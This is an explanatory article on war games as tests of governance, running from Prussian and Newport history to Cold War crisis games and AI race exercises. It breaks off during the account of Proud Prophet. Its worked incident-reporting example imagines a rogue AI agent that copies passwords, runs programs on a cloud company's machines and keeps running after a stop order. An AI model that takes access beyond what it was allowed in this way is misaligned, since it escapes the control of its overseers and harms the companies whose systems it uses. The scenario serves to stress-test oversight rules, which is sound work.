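# War games as tests of governance, and their use for AI arms race scenarios

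## What a war game is and how it tests an institution

A war game is an exercise in which people take roles in a conflict or crisis, make decisions, and face consequences set by rules or referees. Prussian officers gave the method its modern form in the 1820s. Armed forces have since used it to train commanders and try out plans. Companies, emergency services and aid organisations have also adopted it. Since 2018, researchers have run war games about the race to build advanced artificial intelligence (AI), with players acting as governments and AI companies.

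Definitions of a war game differ mainly in how much weight they give the players. An older NATO definition describes a simulation of a military operation under specific rules and data, and doesn't mention players. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) gives as its preferred definition one in which the players' decisions change the course of events and events change the decisions. A 2023 NATO handbook takes much the same view, requiring that people make decisions, meet obstacles ("friction") and deal with the results. Its definition also covers "conflict or competition", so a war game need not involve a war. A regulator, an AI laboratory and a cloud company arguing over a runaway AI system would qualify, provided that someone tells them the results of their choices and they then have to choose again.

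### From the question to the report

A war game starts with someone who has a question. In a defence ministry, this is the sponsor, the senior officer or official who orders the game and approves its aim. The UK Ministry of Defence repeats Francis McHugh's advice, from a 1966 US Naval War College manual, that a game should have one main purpose, either to give commanders practice in making decisions or to give them information for a decision. Elizabeth Bartels, a designer of national security games, tells sponsors in War on the Rocks' *Getting the Most out of Your Wargame* that broad questions tend to produce topics for later analysis, and focused questions more specific hypotheses.

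For example, *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of an exercise by RAND, an American research organisation. The exercise was about a crisis on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. The researchers asked which issues the players tried to make sense of, which capabilities they wished they had, and which response plans they found missing. These questions suit a game because the researchers can answer them by listening to the players, without knowing whether a real AI would behave as it does in the scenario.

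Designers then write the scenario, the story that brings the players to the point of decision. In RAND's exercise, a massive cyberattack hits the United States and nobody knows who is behind it. About a week later in game time, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents (AI systems that act on their own over many steps) are responsible. Designers build many of their own beliefs into the scenario. A game that starts with rogue agents can teach its designers something about how officials react to them, but not how likely such agents are.

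The scenario determines the players' roles. RAND's players acted as members of the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior group that advises the US president, and the facilitator played the National Security Advisor. Larger games divide the players into cells, usually blue for one's own side and red for the opponent. A control team runs the game and plays any party that has no player. According to both handbooks, a game is only as good as its participants, but they differ slightly on whom to invite. The UK Ministry of Defence recommends variety and warns against rooms full of officers with the same background, while NATO sees little evidence that uninformed players contribute anything of value.

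The control team also decides what each side knows. In the Second World War, the Royal Navy's Western Approaches Tactical Unit, which worked out defences against submarines, made players acting as escort commanders look at the game through a screen that restricted their view, and hid the submarines' tracks from them. In games about governments, the control team gives one team an intelligence report that another team never sees, or two reports that contradict each other. News that the control team introduces during play is called an inject.

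Players now make their moves. A turn may stand for an hour or for several years, and a move may be an order, an offer, a threat or a decision to wait. Friction comes from opponents, scarce money or time, and negotiations in which each side has private goals. Players can also spoil a game at this stage by playing safe. NATO has seen participants refuse to decide anything for fear that someone would judge them, so both handbooks insist on a setting where players aren't penalized for failing.

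#### Adjudication

A war game needs a way to decide what each move achieves, which is called adjudication. Suppose one team tries to steal the weights of another team's AI model, the numbers produced by training that largely make up the model. Under *rigid* adjudication, the umpire reads the result from a table, which might give success on a die roll of five or six. Under *free* adjudication, an umpire who understands network security uses their own judgment to decide the result. The UK Ministry of Defence lists two further methods: *semi-rigid*, where the umpire may overrule the table, and *consensual*, where players and adjudicators decide the result collectively.

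Anyone can inspect the rules used in rigid adjudication, but the designers choose the odds. If they decide that a theft succeeds on a roll of five or six, about a third of attempted thefts will succeed over many runs, and that result reflects only their choice. How often players try to steal is much more interesting, although players who know the odds will take them into account.

An umpire who is free to decide outcomes can deal with moves that no table covers, but may become what the UK Ministry of Defence calls a "dominant player". Umpires also tend towards average outcomes, and a game without bad luck will not reveal that a plan depends on good luck. *Wargaming the Complex Battlespace* (Jux and Morris, 2026) warns that adjudication rules and player behaviour can produce vastly different results from the same scenario. The ministry advises using rigid methods for clear problems such as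 combat and freer ones for "soft" problems, which would cover most of AI governance. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, recount how their game *Intelligence Rising* instead began as free-form role play in 2018 and became more rigid the following year.

#### Debrief and after-action report

After the last move, and in some games every day, the players step out of their roles for a debrief and discuss what happened. Jux and Morris consider the reasons for players' choices as valuable as what followed from them, and the debrief is the best chance to ask about those reasons. The UK Ministry of Defence adds that lessons must be logged throughout play because players forget.

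A commercial game shows what can emerge at this stage. Around the end of the Cold War, FMC Corporation, an American maker of armoured vehicles, commissioned a game about a merger with a division of General Dynamics. The FMC team could not strike a deal and concluded that another partner would suit the company better. The head of FMC had them replay the game several times with different assumptions, but the result was the same. Near the end, he asked why nobody had told him that the merger was such a dumb idea. An employee replied, "Because it was your idea, boss." Besides the finding about the merger, this exchange suggested that employees were reluctant to criticise the boss's ideas.

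The after-action report is the written account of the game. For the RAND series, Smith and colleagues compiled dedicated notetakers' notes and looked for issues that came up across the four runs. British practice calls for findings, suggested changes to the game, and a record of each design decision with the reason for it. Outside readers need the record of design decisions most, because it's the only way to tell what the players did from what the designers had built in.

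### Four common forms

The smallest form of war game is the decision game. One person or a small group is given a situation and has a few minutes to make a decision and explain it. There is often only one turn, so players discuss the consequences instead of playing them out, and under NATO's definition it barely counts as a war game. It's still an easy way to find out how differently people interpret the same facts.

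A tabletop exercise is a guided discussion with few formal rules that usually lasts no more than a day. RAND's takes two hours, with 10 to 16 participants who need no preparation, so the team can repeat it with many different groups. Some specialists would require more before calling this a game. The UK Ministry of Defence quotes the political scientist Rex Brynen, who distinguishes seminar games, in which experts argue, decide and face consequences, from structured discussions with no adversary and no consequences that unfold over time. RAND's exercise is close to the line between the two, because its designers wrote both turns in advance, which limits how much a recommendation in the first can change what happens in the second.

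Multi-day games put the teams in separate rooms and let decisions accumulate. A government can make a promise on the first day, break it on the second, and find on the third that nobody believes its next one. These games need many staff and a lot of senior people's time, so they are hard to repeat. According to the British handbook, American experience favours small, cheap, frequent games.

In a matrix game, arguments replace most of the rules. A player announces an action and gives several specific reasons why it should succeed. Other players may give reasons why it should fail. After a short, timed discussion, the umpire decides the outcome, sometimes with a die roll weighted by the strength of the arguments. For example, a player might announce that China persuades a Gulf state to host its data centres, because the state has cheap energy, wants a second supplier and has fallen out with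 Washington. Another player answers that the state depends on American arms. The game's designers don't have to foresee a move for a player to make it, but a fluent player can talk an implausible action into success.

### Bartels's four purposes

War games can be classified by form, meaning how people play them, or by purpose. Bartels (2020) identifies four purposes: system exploration, alternative conditions, innovation and evaluation. Gruetzemacher and colleagues count this study among the most comprehensive on games for policy. The reporting of AI accidents can illustrate all four purposes.

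To explore the system, designers bring a laboratory, a regulator and a cloud company together and watch who depends on whom. To compare conditions, they run the same accident several times and change one thing, such as whether the laboratory faces a fine for a late report. Everything else must stay the same, which favours rigid rules and many runs. A game meant to find new options needs a problem that existing law cannot solve and, instead of rigid rules, an umpire willing to let players pursue odd ideas. To evaluate an action, designers play out the consequences of a definite proposal.

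Results from one kind of game do not transfer well to another. If the umpire accepts a clever scheme to keep the inventors inventing without scrutinizing it, the scheme's success in the game is not evidence that it would work in reality.

### How to stress-test a rule

Stress-testing a governance framework is mainly a form of evaluation. Designers subject a law, plan, treaty or chain of authority to a simulated shock and look for where it fails. The term comes from banking, where supervisors calculate whether a bank's capital would survive a severe recession. People were also testing regulations on players before the current interest in AI. *Regulation crash-test* (Olejniczak, Wolański and Widawski, 2018), for example, uses serious games in policy design.

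Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, applies the banking comparison to AI. He proposes that laboratories report dangerous capabilities and security breaches to a government clearinghouse, which would pass them to expert groups with response plans ready. He worries that people may discover a risk and not act on it, so he would test the system with exercises, such as one in which an insider tries to smuggle out a laboratory's internal AI agent. He would measure time to triage (how long it takes to sort a report by severity), the uptake of countermeasures, how long a breach lasts before someone ends it, and the quality of the laboratory's disclosures. Mehta only proposes these exercises and reports no results from any. He also concedes that the comparison with banks fails in places, since AI capability has no balance sheet to audit. Observers can still time the responses in an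 exercise, though this is a cruder measure than a capital ratio.

Suppose a law requires a laboratory to report any dangerous AI incident to a national regulator within 72 hours. The designers of a war game would first break that requirement into statements that could turn out false.

| Question | Statement to test | What observers record |
|---|---|---|
| Who notices? | Staff on duty recognise the event as a dangerous AI incident. | Time to detection |
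| Who has authority? | One named person can send the report without asking anyone. | People consulted, time to decision |
| How fast? | The regulator has the report within 72 hours. | Hours from the event, and from detection, to the report |
| With what information? | The regulator can choose a response from the report alone. | Questions the regulator sends back |
| Who complies? | The laboratory reports even when it hurts, and others obey the regulator's order. | Delays, omissions, refusals |

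Three teams play the laboratory, the regulator and a cloud company. At six on a Friday evening, an AI agent inside the laboratory copies a set of passwords and starts running programs on the cloud company's machines. At hour 19 the control team hands the laboratory an unusual bill. The laboratory's engineer records it as a software fault, and the team doesn't work out that the agent caused it until hour 31. Its lawyer then argues that an incident without victims is not "dangerous". At hour 40 the control team announces that a rival will release a new model next week, and the chief executive no longer wants any publicity. At hour 68 the team decides to report the incident, and at hour 70 it sends two paragraphs.

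So the laboratory has met the legal deadline with two hours to spare. But it's Monday afternoon, and the regulator's team doesn't read the report until Tuesday at nine (hour 87). The team asks for the logs, and on Wednesday at nine (hour 111) it issues an order to stop the agent. The agent is still running when the cloud company replies that the regulator has no power over it.

The control team chose when the bill arrived, so the first 19 hours don't measure the players' performance. The 12 hours of confusion and the 37 hours from detection to decision did come from the players, but these figures are only rough, because a half-day game compresses five days into a few hours and the control team decides how much game time an argument takes. The points of failure are more reliable findings. Nobody had specified whether the 72-hour deadline runs from the event or from its detection. With four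 more hours of argument, the report would have arrived at hour 74, which is late if the deadline runs from the event but more than a day early if it runs from detection. The game also led people to check the statute, where anyone can confirm that the power over the cloud company is missing. The designers have no similar way to check whether a real lawyer would stall as the one in the game did.

The next step is to repair the rule (start the clock at the first alert, let a duty officer report, staff the regulator's desk at weekends) and play again with different people and a different shock. The laboratory's team needs something to lose in every run. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (Paz, 2025) argues that companies adapt to regulation instead of simply absorbing it, and a scripted laboratory that always obeys would hide that behaviour. For example, once a duty officer can report, the team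 might start to label every incident a software fault. If everything goes well, the designers learn only that one group managed one bad weekend, which is less useful than a single clear failure.

### Forecasts, simulations and game theory

A forecast gives the probability of an event, while a war game produces one path that events might take. The UK Ministry of Defence stresses that a game can show an outcome is plausible without showing it is probable. The Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford that is building an archive of war games, sees their value in explaining why and how an outcome came about. The ministry's handbook also cites some evidence that role play predicts decisions in human conflicts better than a single expert or game theory does, which is in slight tension with its warning about probability. How far results carry over to real events, including what a small number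 of runs can show statistically, is a large and separate question.

In a computer simulation, a program applies fixed rules to a set of starting values, and an analyst can run it ten thousand times overnight. War games may use such programs to adjudicate moves, but NATO does not call something a war game if an automated system also makes the decisions. The two methods complement each other. As a game designer points out in War on the Rocks, war games should not be expected to predict credibly how a new weapon will perform, and modelling and field trials are better suited to that. NATO also distinguishes war games from exercises that check whether staff follow their procedures, although the term "tabletop exercise" is used for both.

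Game theory reduces a conflict to players, options and payoffs, and derives what rational players would do. Suppose two AI companies can each slow down or race. If both slow down, each gets 3; if both race, each gets 1; if only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Racing gives a company a higher payoff whatever its rival does (4 against 3, or 1 against 0), so both race and get 1 instead of 3. Given these payoffs, the conclusion is certain. Such models can also reveal effects that few players would discover. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes a model in which investment in safety can increase the risk, because it encourages companies to deploy less mature systems sooner. A war game can't prove its conclusions, but its designers don't have to fix the payoffs, and its players can propose an option that the model lacks, such as inspecting each other's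 data centres.

### What "AI arms race" means

In an arms race, rival states build up weapons in response to each other because each fears falling behind. Politicians and journalists use the phrase for AI competition, mostly between the United States and China, in which states or companies try to build more capable systems first and each is afraid to slow down. Hatz, who reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, finds that scholars tend to reject the label for AI competition as a whole. Their main reason is that AI is a general-purpose technology with uses throughout the economy, whereas a missile is only a weapon. Many prefer "technology race", while accepting that an arms race in military uses of AI could form part of it. A game designer who pictures an arms race will include roles for presidents and generals, but may leave out the companies that build the systems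 and the suppliers of their chips.

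## The Prussian map game and the naval games at Newport

The Prussian game grew out of chess. In earlier German war games, infantry and cavalry pieces moved from square to square, so rivers ran in straight lines and turned at right angles, and a piece that lost a fight left the board. George Leopold von Reisswitz, a Prussian nobleman, removed the squares. In 1812 he gave King Frederick William III a cabinet about six feet across, with porcelain tiles that players could arrange into different landscapes and porcelain blocks for the troops. The royal family played the game often. But the cabinet was too expensive to copy, and Reisswitz hadn't finished the rules for close combat.

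His son Georg, a junior officer, turned it into a game an army could use. He replaced the tiles with the accurate topographical maps the Prussian army had recently adopted, and worked on the rules with other young officers in Berlin. After a demonstration in 1824, the chief of the general staff called it "schooling for war", and the king ordered a set for every regiment.

### Maps, orders and an umpire

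The younger Reisswitz used a scale of 1:8,000, at which 400 paces (about 250 metres) cover just over three centimetres. He cut the blocks to the same scale, so a formation took up as much ground on the map as it would in the field. Each turn represented two minutes. In that time a cavalry squadron could move 400 paces over open ground, 250 through light forest or 100 uphill.

Players never touched the blocks. They gave the umpire written orders for their troops, and he moved each block as he thought real troops would have understood the order. Players on the same side also had to write to each other, and the umpire could delay a message for a turn or two, lose it, or hand it to the enemy. He put only the troops that both sides could see on the map and kept track of the others in his head. Schuurman, a historian of the game, says the father's version had an umpire, written orders and separate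 rooms, although other accounts credit the son with the umpire.

### One exchange of fire

Reisswitz gave every formation a number of points for the damage it could absorb. A half-battalion of 450 infantrymen had 90 points, or one for every five men. A squadron of 90 riders had 60, which made a rider more than three times as hard to kill as an infantryman. His reason was that cavalry moved faster and in looser formation. To find the damage, the umpire rolled one of five special dice, depending on who was firing and under what conditions. He recorded the result on the losses table, a sheet with columns of numbered dots, by moving a pin down one dot for each point lost.

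Suppose a Red and a Blue half-battalion, both at full strength, fire at each other in the open for four turns, and a Blue artillery battery joins in on the third. The damage figures below are invented, but the umpire's actions follow Reisswitz's rules.

| Turn | Damage to Red | Red's total | Damage to Blue | Blue's total | Change on the map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 9 (45 men) | 7 | 7 (35 men) | None |
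| 2 | 8 | 17 (85 men) | 6 | 13 (65 men) | The umpire swaps Red's block for one five-sixths as long |
| 3 | 16 | 33 (165 men) | 4 | 17 (85 men) | Red's block shrinks to four-sixths, Blue's to five-sixths |
| 4 | 13 | 46 (230 men) | 3 | 20 (100 men) | The umpire removes Red's block |

Red's block leaves the map once it has lost 45 points, half its strength, because by then the survivors would usually have run away. Infantry of the period fought in long, close lines, so a shorter block, five-sixths of the full length, leaves a gap beside its neighbour that the enemy can pass through. Red's commander sees that gap at the end of turn 2 and has four minutes of battle to fill it from his reserve. He must send the order in writing, and the umpire may deliver it late.

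### Why Verdy du Vernois dropped the tables

Over the next half-century, clubs and individual officers kept revising the rules, mostly to add detail. After the wars of 1866 and 1870, many more Prussian officers wanted to play, but few were willing to learn the rules, so the army ran short of umpires. Lieutenant Wilhelm Meckel complained in the 1870s that the rules stopped umpires from using their experience, and that no set of rules could cover everything that might happen in a battle. He kept the dice and the losses tables, though he thought the casualty sums slowed the game without much effect on what players decided.

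Three years after Meckel's first treatise, Colonel Verdy du Vernois proposed in *The Tactical War Game* (1876) to drop those as well and let the umpire decide every outcome from his own expertise. His players talked to the umpire instead of writing to him. Verdy considered only an umpire and hidden information essential.

Under Verdy's method, a regiment needed only an experienced officer and a map, and the players spent their time on decisions instead of arithmetic. The officer corps took to it quickly. But in the exchange above, Red's commander could have asked to see the pin, and any umpire with the same dice rolls would have reached the same total. With free adjudication, an umpire who believes in frontal attacks will tend to let them succeed. This matters little in teaching, where pupils come to learn from the senior officer's experience, but it is a serious weakness in a game meant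 to find out whether that officer is wrong.

Other armies started to copy the Prussian game after Prussia defeated France in 1870–71, and many observers credited the game with the victory. The evidence for this is thin, since Prussia may also have educated its staff officers better than its opponents did. Any contribution came from games played with tables and dice, because Verdy's book appeared five years after the war.

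### The tiled floor at Newport

Unlike Verdy, the US Naval War College in Newport, Rhode Island, relied on detailed rules. These eventually filled 160 pages, and umpires needed a further 200 pages of tables for gunfire alone. *The Blue Sword* (Vlahos, 1980) draws on the college's surviving records of 318 games between 1919 and 1941. The senior class of 1932, which Vlahos treats as typical, spent 304 of its 326 days on games.

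The college code-named the United States Blue, Japan Orange and Britain Red. Of the 136 strategic games, which covered whole campaigns, 127 had Japan as the enemy. Of the 106 purely tactical games, which covered single battles, 52 were against Britain, 49 against Japan and 5 against a coalition of Germany and Italy. The US Navy expected to fight Japan, but its officers wanted to measure themselves against the Royal Navy, which had the strongest line of battleships.

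At the start of a campaign, each side drew its fleet's course on tracing paper without seeing the other's, and the umpires combined the two on a master plot. When the fleets met, play moved to a large hall with a tiled floor, where eight inches represented 2,000 yards, or about one nautical mile. Each move represented three minutes, so a fleet steaming at 20 knots advanced eight inches per move. The model battleships were made of lead and less than an inch long, and wooden screens hid the fleets from each other until they came within sight.

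The damage rules resembled those in Reisswitz's game. A battleship could absorb 15 to 20 hits from 14-inch shells, a cruiser three to five, and a destroyer hardly more than one. Working out how many hits a ship had taken required much more work than in his game. A single move could require 45 calculations, with corrections for range, smoke, glare, the roll of the ship and earlier damage to its guns. Three minutes of battle could take an hour to play, so admirals in the game had far more time to think than they would have had at sea.

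### How the plan for a Pacific war changed

For years most games against Japan followed the same basic plan. As soon as war broke out, the American battle fleet would sail the 4,767 nautical miles from Honolulu to Manila, free the Philippines and beat the Japanese fleet. Japanese submarines, destroyers and bombers would attack the American fleet on the way, and on arrival it would have no safe harbour to repair the damage.

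In a 1923 game, Blue reached the southern Philippines with 15 battleships and other large warships still active. In 1928 it had 10 battleships afloat, and in 1933 only 7 were undamaged. These figures don't measure quite the same thing, so they can't prove that the crossing became deadlier each time. The 1933 game was still a shock. Orange made two massed torpedo attacks at night but kept its battleships out of the fighting, fresh to meet what was left of the American fleet. In the discussions afterwards, many players objected that a rush to the Philippines "could not be done".

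By 1935 Blue was advancing in stages through the Japanese-held islands of the central Pacific and building a base at Truk, an atoll in the Carolines. In the 1938 games, Blue moved from Eniwetok to Ponape and Truk, then to Yap and Peleliu. The 1939 game started in the third year of the simulated war.

Accounts differ on how much of this change was due to the games. In *Winning a Future War*, Friedman (2018) argues that they made an enormous and perhaps decisive contribution to the fleet that won the war, although their influence declined after 1933. In an essay for the Hoover Institution, he credits the change of plan to a single document, the evaluator's comments on the 1933 game, which led the Chief of Naval Operations to revise the plan into roughly the one the navy carried out in 1943–45. The Diplomat's *Wargames Losing Is Learning Learning Is Winning* (2020) also treats that game as the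 turning point. *Being "Red"*, published by CIMSEC, an American maritime security centre, gives a broader explanation, arguing that better intelligence, a growing awareness of supply problems and more sophisticated games had already made it clear by the early 1930s that the navy might lose.

The broader explanation seems more likely, because the losses of 1933 came from the college's own torpedo tables. The lack of a harbour, however, matched the real ocean. Seven years of planning on paper might have led to the same conclusion, but a commander in a game is less likely to overlook the problem when his damaged ships have nowhere to go.

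### Nimitz's claim

Admiral Chester Nimitz, a graduate of the college, commanded the US Pacific Fleet in the war against Japan. After the war, he made a claim about the college's games that advocates of war gaming have repeated ever since. The quotation site Quotewise, which gives no date or occasion, has him saying that officers had played the war in so many ways that "nothing that happened during the war was a surprise" except the kamikaze attacks, in which Japanese pilots deliberately crashed their aircraft into ships. The historian Craig Symonds gives a milder version in the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Nimitz Diary Unveils Naval War College Legacy of Learning*, where the games had anticipated "at some level" everything Nimitz met except the kamikaze.

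Vlahos's account of the records makes it possible to check the claim against what happened.

| Subject | In the games | In the war |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Later games assumed years of fighting | Three years and nine months |
| Route | Island by island, with a main base at Truk | Island by island, but American forces bypassed Truk |
| Landings | A 1929 game put four divisions ashore south of Manila in October, with small carriers supporting them | American forces returned to the Philippines in October 1944 |
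| Supply | The same game used 137 oil tankers; players in 1933 urged refuelling at sea | Refuelling at sea became routine |
| Opening | The battle fleet sails west | Japan wrecks the battle fleet in Pearl Harbor |
| Main weapon | Battleships, with aircraft in support | Aircraft carriers |
| Climax | One decisive clash of battleships | It never came |

The games anticipated a lot about the war, particularly about distance and supply. Vlahos finds that many tactical games against Japan, in which detached groups of ships fought at night or in narrow waters, resembled the real war much more than the games of grand battles did. Willis Lee and Jesse Oldendorf, who both took part in exercises with model battleships at Newport in July 1928, were the last American admirals to lead battleships against enemy battleships, in 1942 and 1944.

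But Pearl Harbor alone disproves the stronger version of Nimitz's claim. Vlahos lists a few games, most of them from the first years, as concerning the defence of Hawaii or Panama, but his one-line entries mention no surprise attack by carriers on a fleet at anchor. The fleet had crossed the Pacific 127 times in the games, but at Pearl Harbor it lost its battleships before it could leave port. The games did not prepare anyone for the atomic bomb either, and Nimitz's exception does not cover it.

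Aircraft are a less clear case. A quarter of the rules covered them, compared with about 9 percent for gunfire, and the designers recognised that carriers could strike with bombs and torpedoes. But they misjudged how aircraft would affect battleships, and treated aircraft mainly as scouts, spotters and protection for them.

The milder version, that the games anticipated everything "at some level", is hard to refute and therefore not very informative. With 318 games on record, almost any event of the war is likely to resemble something in one of them. A game counts as a prediction only if it stood out from the others before the event, and a planner in 1940 had no way of knowing that the October landing of 1929 would prove a good guess while 52 battles against the Royal Navy would not.

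On the kamikaze attacks, Vlahos observes that chance in the games could produce only outcomes the designers had imagined. A player who had thought of crashing his aircraft into a ship would probably have found no table for determining the result.

### What the players learned

The games could have trained officers to handle the war even if every prediction had failed. Jon Scott Logel, a professor in the college's war gaming department, rejects the view that the games succeeded as tools of prediction. In an essay for the Hoover Institution, he credits them instead with producing leaders who could win "a war fundamentally different from what they had anticipated". Nimitz had said something similar before there was any victory to explain. Speaking to the graduating class on 2 December 1941, five days before Pearl Harbor, he praised the college for strengthening its students' reasoning and making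 them better able to attack perplexing problems.

Friedman's essay for the Hoover Institution gives the best individual examples. Both sides in the games used large numbers of aircraft, so officers who had never flown learned what aircraft could do. When they studied at Newport, Raymond Spruance was a cruiser specialist and William Halsey a destroyer specialist. Halsey left wanting aviation training, and both later commanded carrier forces. Friedman contrasts this with Britain's naval college, where students in the 1930s heard one lecture on naval aviation and played one game. He considers the Royal Navy's record in the air undistinguished on the whole. This suggests that the games helped, but the two navies differed in many ways besides their courses.

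A comparison within the US Navy would be better but is hardly possible. The war plans division accepted only officers who had been through the games, so there is no group of planners who hadn't played. CIMSEC's *Interwar-Period Gaming Today for Conflicts Tomorrow* points out that the navy also ran full-scale exercises at sea and did a good deal of analysis. Nobody can now separate their effects from those of the games. Many of the people who have studied the question also had ties to the institution. The college's press published Vlahos, Friedman wrote his history under a government contract, and Logel works at the college. Logel acknowledges that descriptions of the Newport games have tended to change with the needs of whoever was promoting war gaming.

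Training can also teach the wrong thing. Vlahos describes an officer corps that had rehearsed a decisive battleship action for two decades and longed to win one. At Leyte Gulf in 1944, Halsey sent his battleships in too late to bring about such a battle. The American victory ended Japan's sea power anyway, but many officers remembered it as a missed opportunity, and Halsey was still furious about the criticism in 1958.

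The lectures that went with the games were worse. From 1915 to 1939, speakers at the college taught, with few changes, that the Japanese lacked initiative and originality. In a 1933 game, American officers who had heard such lectures played the Japanese side, attacked boldly at night and crippled the American fleet, so they evidently didn't have to act out the stereotype. But none of the players could say what a Japanese admiral would really have decided. Japan's navy also gamed its campaigns in detail, including the operation at Midway, so war gaming alone can't explain why the United States won.

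## Cold War crisis games on Vietnam and nuclear war

The players at Newport commanded fleets in a war that had already started. After 1945, American strategists worried more about decisions made earlier and at a higher level, such as how a government should answer a threat to Berlin, or whether it should ever fire a nuclear weapon. A table of shell hits could not determine the result of such a decision, because the result depended on what another government believed and wanted.

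In the mid-1950s, the social scientists Herbert Goldhamer and Hans Speier developed a game for these decisions at RAND, which then did most of its research for the US Air Force. Teams of players represented governments. A team might propose a treaty, issue a threat or move troops, and referees ruled out anything the real government had no power to do. Someone playing "Nature" introduced events that no government controlled, such as a famine or the death of a leader. In *Some Observations on Political Gaming*, Goldhamer and Speier (1959) valued the game as education, as a way to try out a strategy before real events tested it, and as a source of research problems, but they did not list prediction among its benefits.

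*Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021), a study of RAND's archives, finds that RAND's mathematicians were quick to launch nuclear weapons in their Cold War games, while its social scientists held back in theirs. Both groups worked for the same institution and studied the same enemy. Many of RAND's staff had fled from the Second World War or lived through it, and few took the subject lightly. Nobody designed the games as an experiment, so the comparison can't show whether the players' training or something else about their games caused the difference. But a sponsor who had watched only one group would have been badly misled about how Americans behave in a nuclear crisis.

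Lincoln Bloomfield, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), took up political games in 1958. He had help from RAND, and *Three Experiments in Political Gaming* (1959) reports that Paul Kecskemeti, a RAND specialist in Central and Eastern Europe, attended one of the early games. In *Political Gaming* (1959), a lecture at the US Army War College, Bloomfield admitted that people still raised their eyebrows at grown men playing such games. Nevertheless, 148 people took part in his group's first nine exercises.

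Bloomfield's main collaborator was Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied threats and bargaining. Schelling argued that nobody, however careful, can list the things that would never occur to them, but an opponent in the next room will think of some. In the kind of game he and Bloomfield developed, each team read an account of a crisis, argued until it had a decision, and sent it to the control team, which combined the moves and wrote the next part of the story. The Pentagon adopted this approach, according to the MIT Security Studies Program's *Wargaming Lab*. By the mid-1960s, its Joint War Games Agency, which worked for the Joint Chiefs of Staff (the heads of the armed services), was holding games for senior or cabinet-level officials three or four times a year.

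### The SIGMA games of 1964

In early 1964, communist insurgents backed by North Vietnam were gaining ground in South Vietnam, where the United States had about 16,000 military advisers. Several of President Lyndon Johnson's advisers wanted to bomb the North in gradually heavier steps until its government in Hanoi decided that supporting the insurgents was not worth the damage. The plan depended on a guess about when Hanoi would give in.

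The Joint War Games Agency's *SIGMA I-64 Final Report*, now declassified, covers a game held from 6 to 9 April 1964 to test the strategies Washington was considering for an escalating conflict in Vietnam. The game had two moves, free adjudication, and three teams of about 15 people each from the government, the armed forces and the intelligence agencies. A second game, SIGMA II-64, followed at the Pentagon in September.

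The players were unusually senior. The Hoover Institution says they included McGeorge Bundy, Johnson's national security adviser; Curtis LeMay, the Air Force chief; and Earle Wheeler, who became chairman of the Joint Chiefs that July. Bundy's invitation to the April game and his acceptance are in the same file as the Joint War Games Agency's *SIGMA I-64 Memorandum to Planning Group Members May 19, 1964* (1964).

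In the games, bombing did not make North Vietnam give up fighting in the South, and the United States became bogged down in a long war. Kempster (1985), in *1964 U.S. War Game an Accurate Forecast of Failure in Vietnam*, described the games in the Los Angeles Times two decades later, when readers could compare them with the actual war. Johnson began sustained bombing of the North in March 1965 and continued it until November 1968, but Hanoi went on fighting. By 1968 the United States had more than half a million troops in Vietnam. It withdrew its last combat forces in 1973, and the North took Saigon in 1975.

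The Hoover Institution also credits the games with predicting the dates on which the bombing would start and US Marines would land at Da Nang. A control team has to put dates in its scenario, and this team belonged to the Joint Staff, which was also drawing up targets for the bombing. If the dates matched, it may be because the designers already knew the plans.

The forecast of failure is better evidence, but American officials played the communist side, and American umpires judged how much damage it could withstand. The games therefore recorded what a few dozen well-informed officials thought about Hanoi's endurance, rather than measuring it, though those officials did have to commit to their views in front of colleagues. The finding about the war's length is weaker still, because teams that make two moves can't play out years of fighting, and the control team had to fill in most of that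 time.

### Why a correct warning changed nothing

The Hoover Institution finds little evidence that the SIGMA games influenced policy. Simple disbelief in the games doesn't explain Bundy's position very well. In February 1965, after visiting South Vietnam, he recommended sustained air attacks on the North. In his memorandum to Johnson, he put the odds of success somewhere between 25 and 75 percent and argued that "even if it fails, the policy will be worth it", since nobody could then accuse the United States of not having done all it could.

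Bundy had therefore accepted that the bombing might well fail, but he thought losing South Vietnam without a fight would be worse. A game about bombing helps a decision-maker compare the two only if other teams play out the alternative, such as a negotiated withdrawal, and find out how bad it is.

People could also draw opposite lessons from the same result. LeMay had long wanted a much heavier campaign, and someone with his views would see the failure of gradual bombing in a game as a reason to drop more bombs sooner. George Ball, the under secretary of state, would have concluded that the bombing shouldn't start at all. Ball set out his doubts in a long memorandum in October 1964, but it didn't change the policy either, so the games' format probably wasn't why their warnings failed.

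The Joint War Games Agency's *SIGMA II-65 Final Report* describes a three-move game held from 26 to 30 July 1965. The players were officers from lieutenant colonel to major general and civilians of similar rank. More senior people watched a video summary and then discussed the game. On 28 July, the third day of play, President Johnson announced on television that he was raising American forces in Vietnam from 75,000 to 125,000, so the game's conclusions came too late to inform that decision.

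Readers today know which warning was right, so they can easily judge Johnson too harshly. His advisers also warned him that communism would spread through South-East Asia if South Vietnam fell, and that China might enter the war if he attacked the North too heavily. He could not act on all of these warnings. Criticising him for ignoring the games is fair only if their result was better supported at the time than the competing warnings, and a couple of games with free adjudication are weak evidence. A sponsor can address this problem by writing down before play what result would make them drop the plan, but there is no sign that anyone in Washington did so.

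### Proud Prophet, 1983

Schelling later got the decision-makers themselves to play. He had wanted to hold a superpower crisis game under President Kennedy, but Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, opposed it. In November 1981 Schelling discussed the idea with Caspar Weinberger, Ronald Reagan's defence secretary, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The game would test the existing war plans under the stress of a crisis, and both men would take part.

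The result was Proud Prophet. Frank Jones, a former Pentagon official, reconstructs the game in *Chinese Nuclear Strategy*, an article in War Room, the US Army War College's online journal. His main sources are a New York Times article and two participants: Phillip Karber, who helped create the game, and Paul Bracken, who chronicled it. The Pentagon has released the after-action report, but censors removed so much that the findings are missing.

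The game took a year and a half to prepare. Play began on 13 June 1983 and ran round the clock for 12 days spread over seven weeks. Several hundred people took part, from the armed forces, the CIA, the State Department and elsewhere. Schelling directed the control team. Weinberger and General John Vessey, by then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, made the final decisions in secret. Weinberger thought the others would play differently if they knew he was involved, and that a leak would alarm Moscow, so Karber and a retired general stood in for them.

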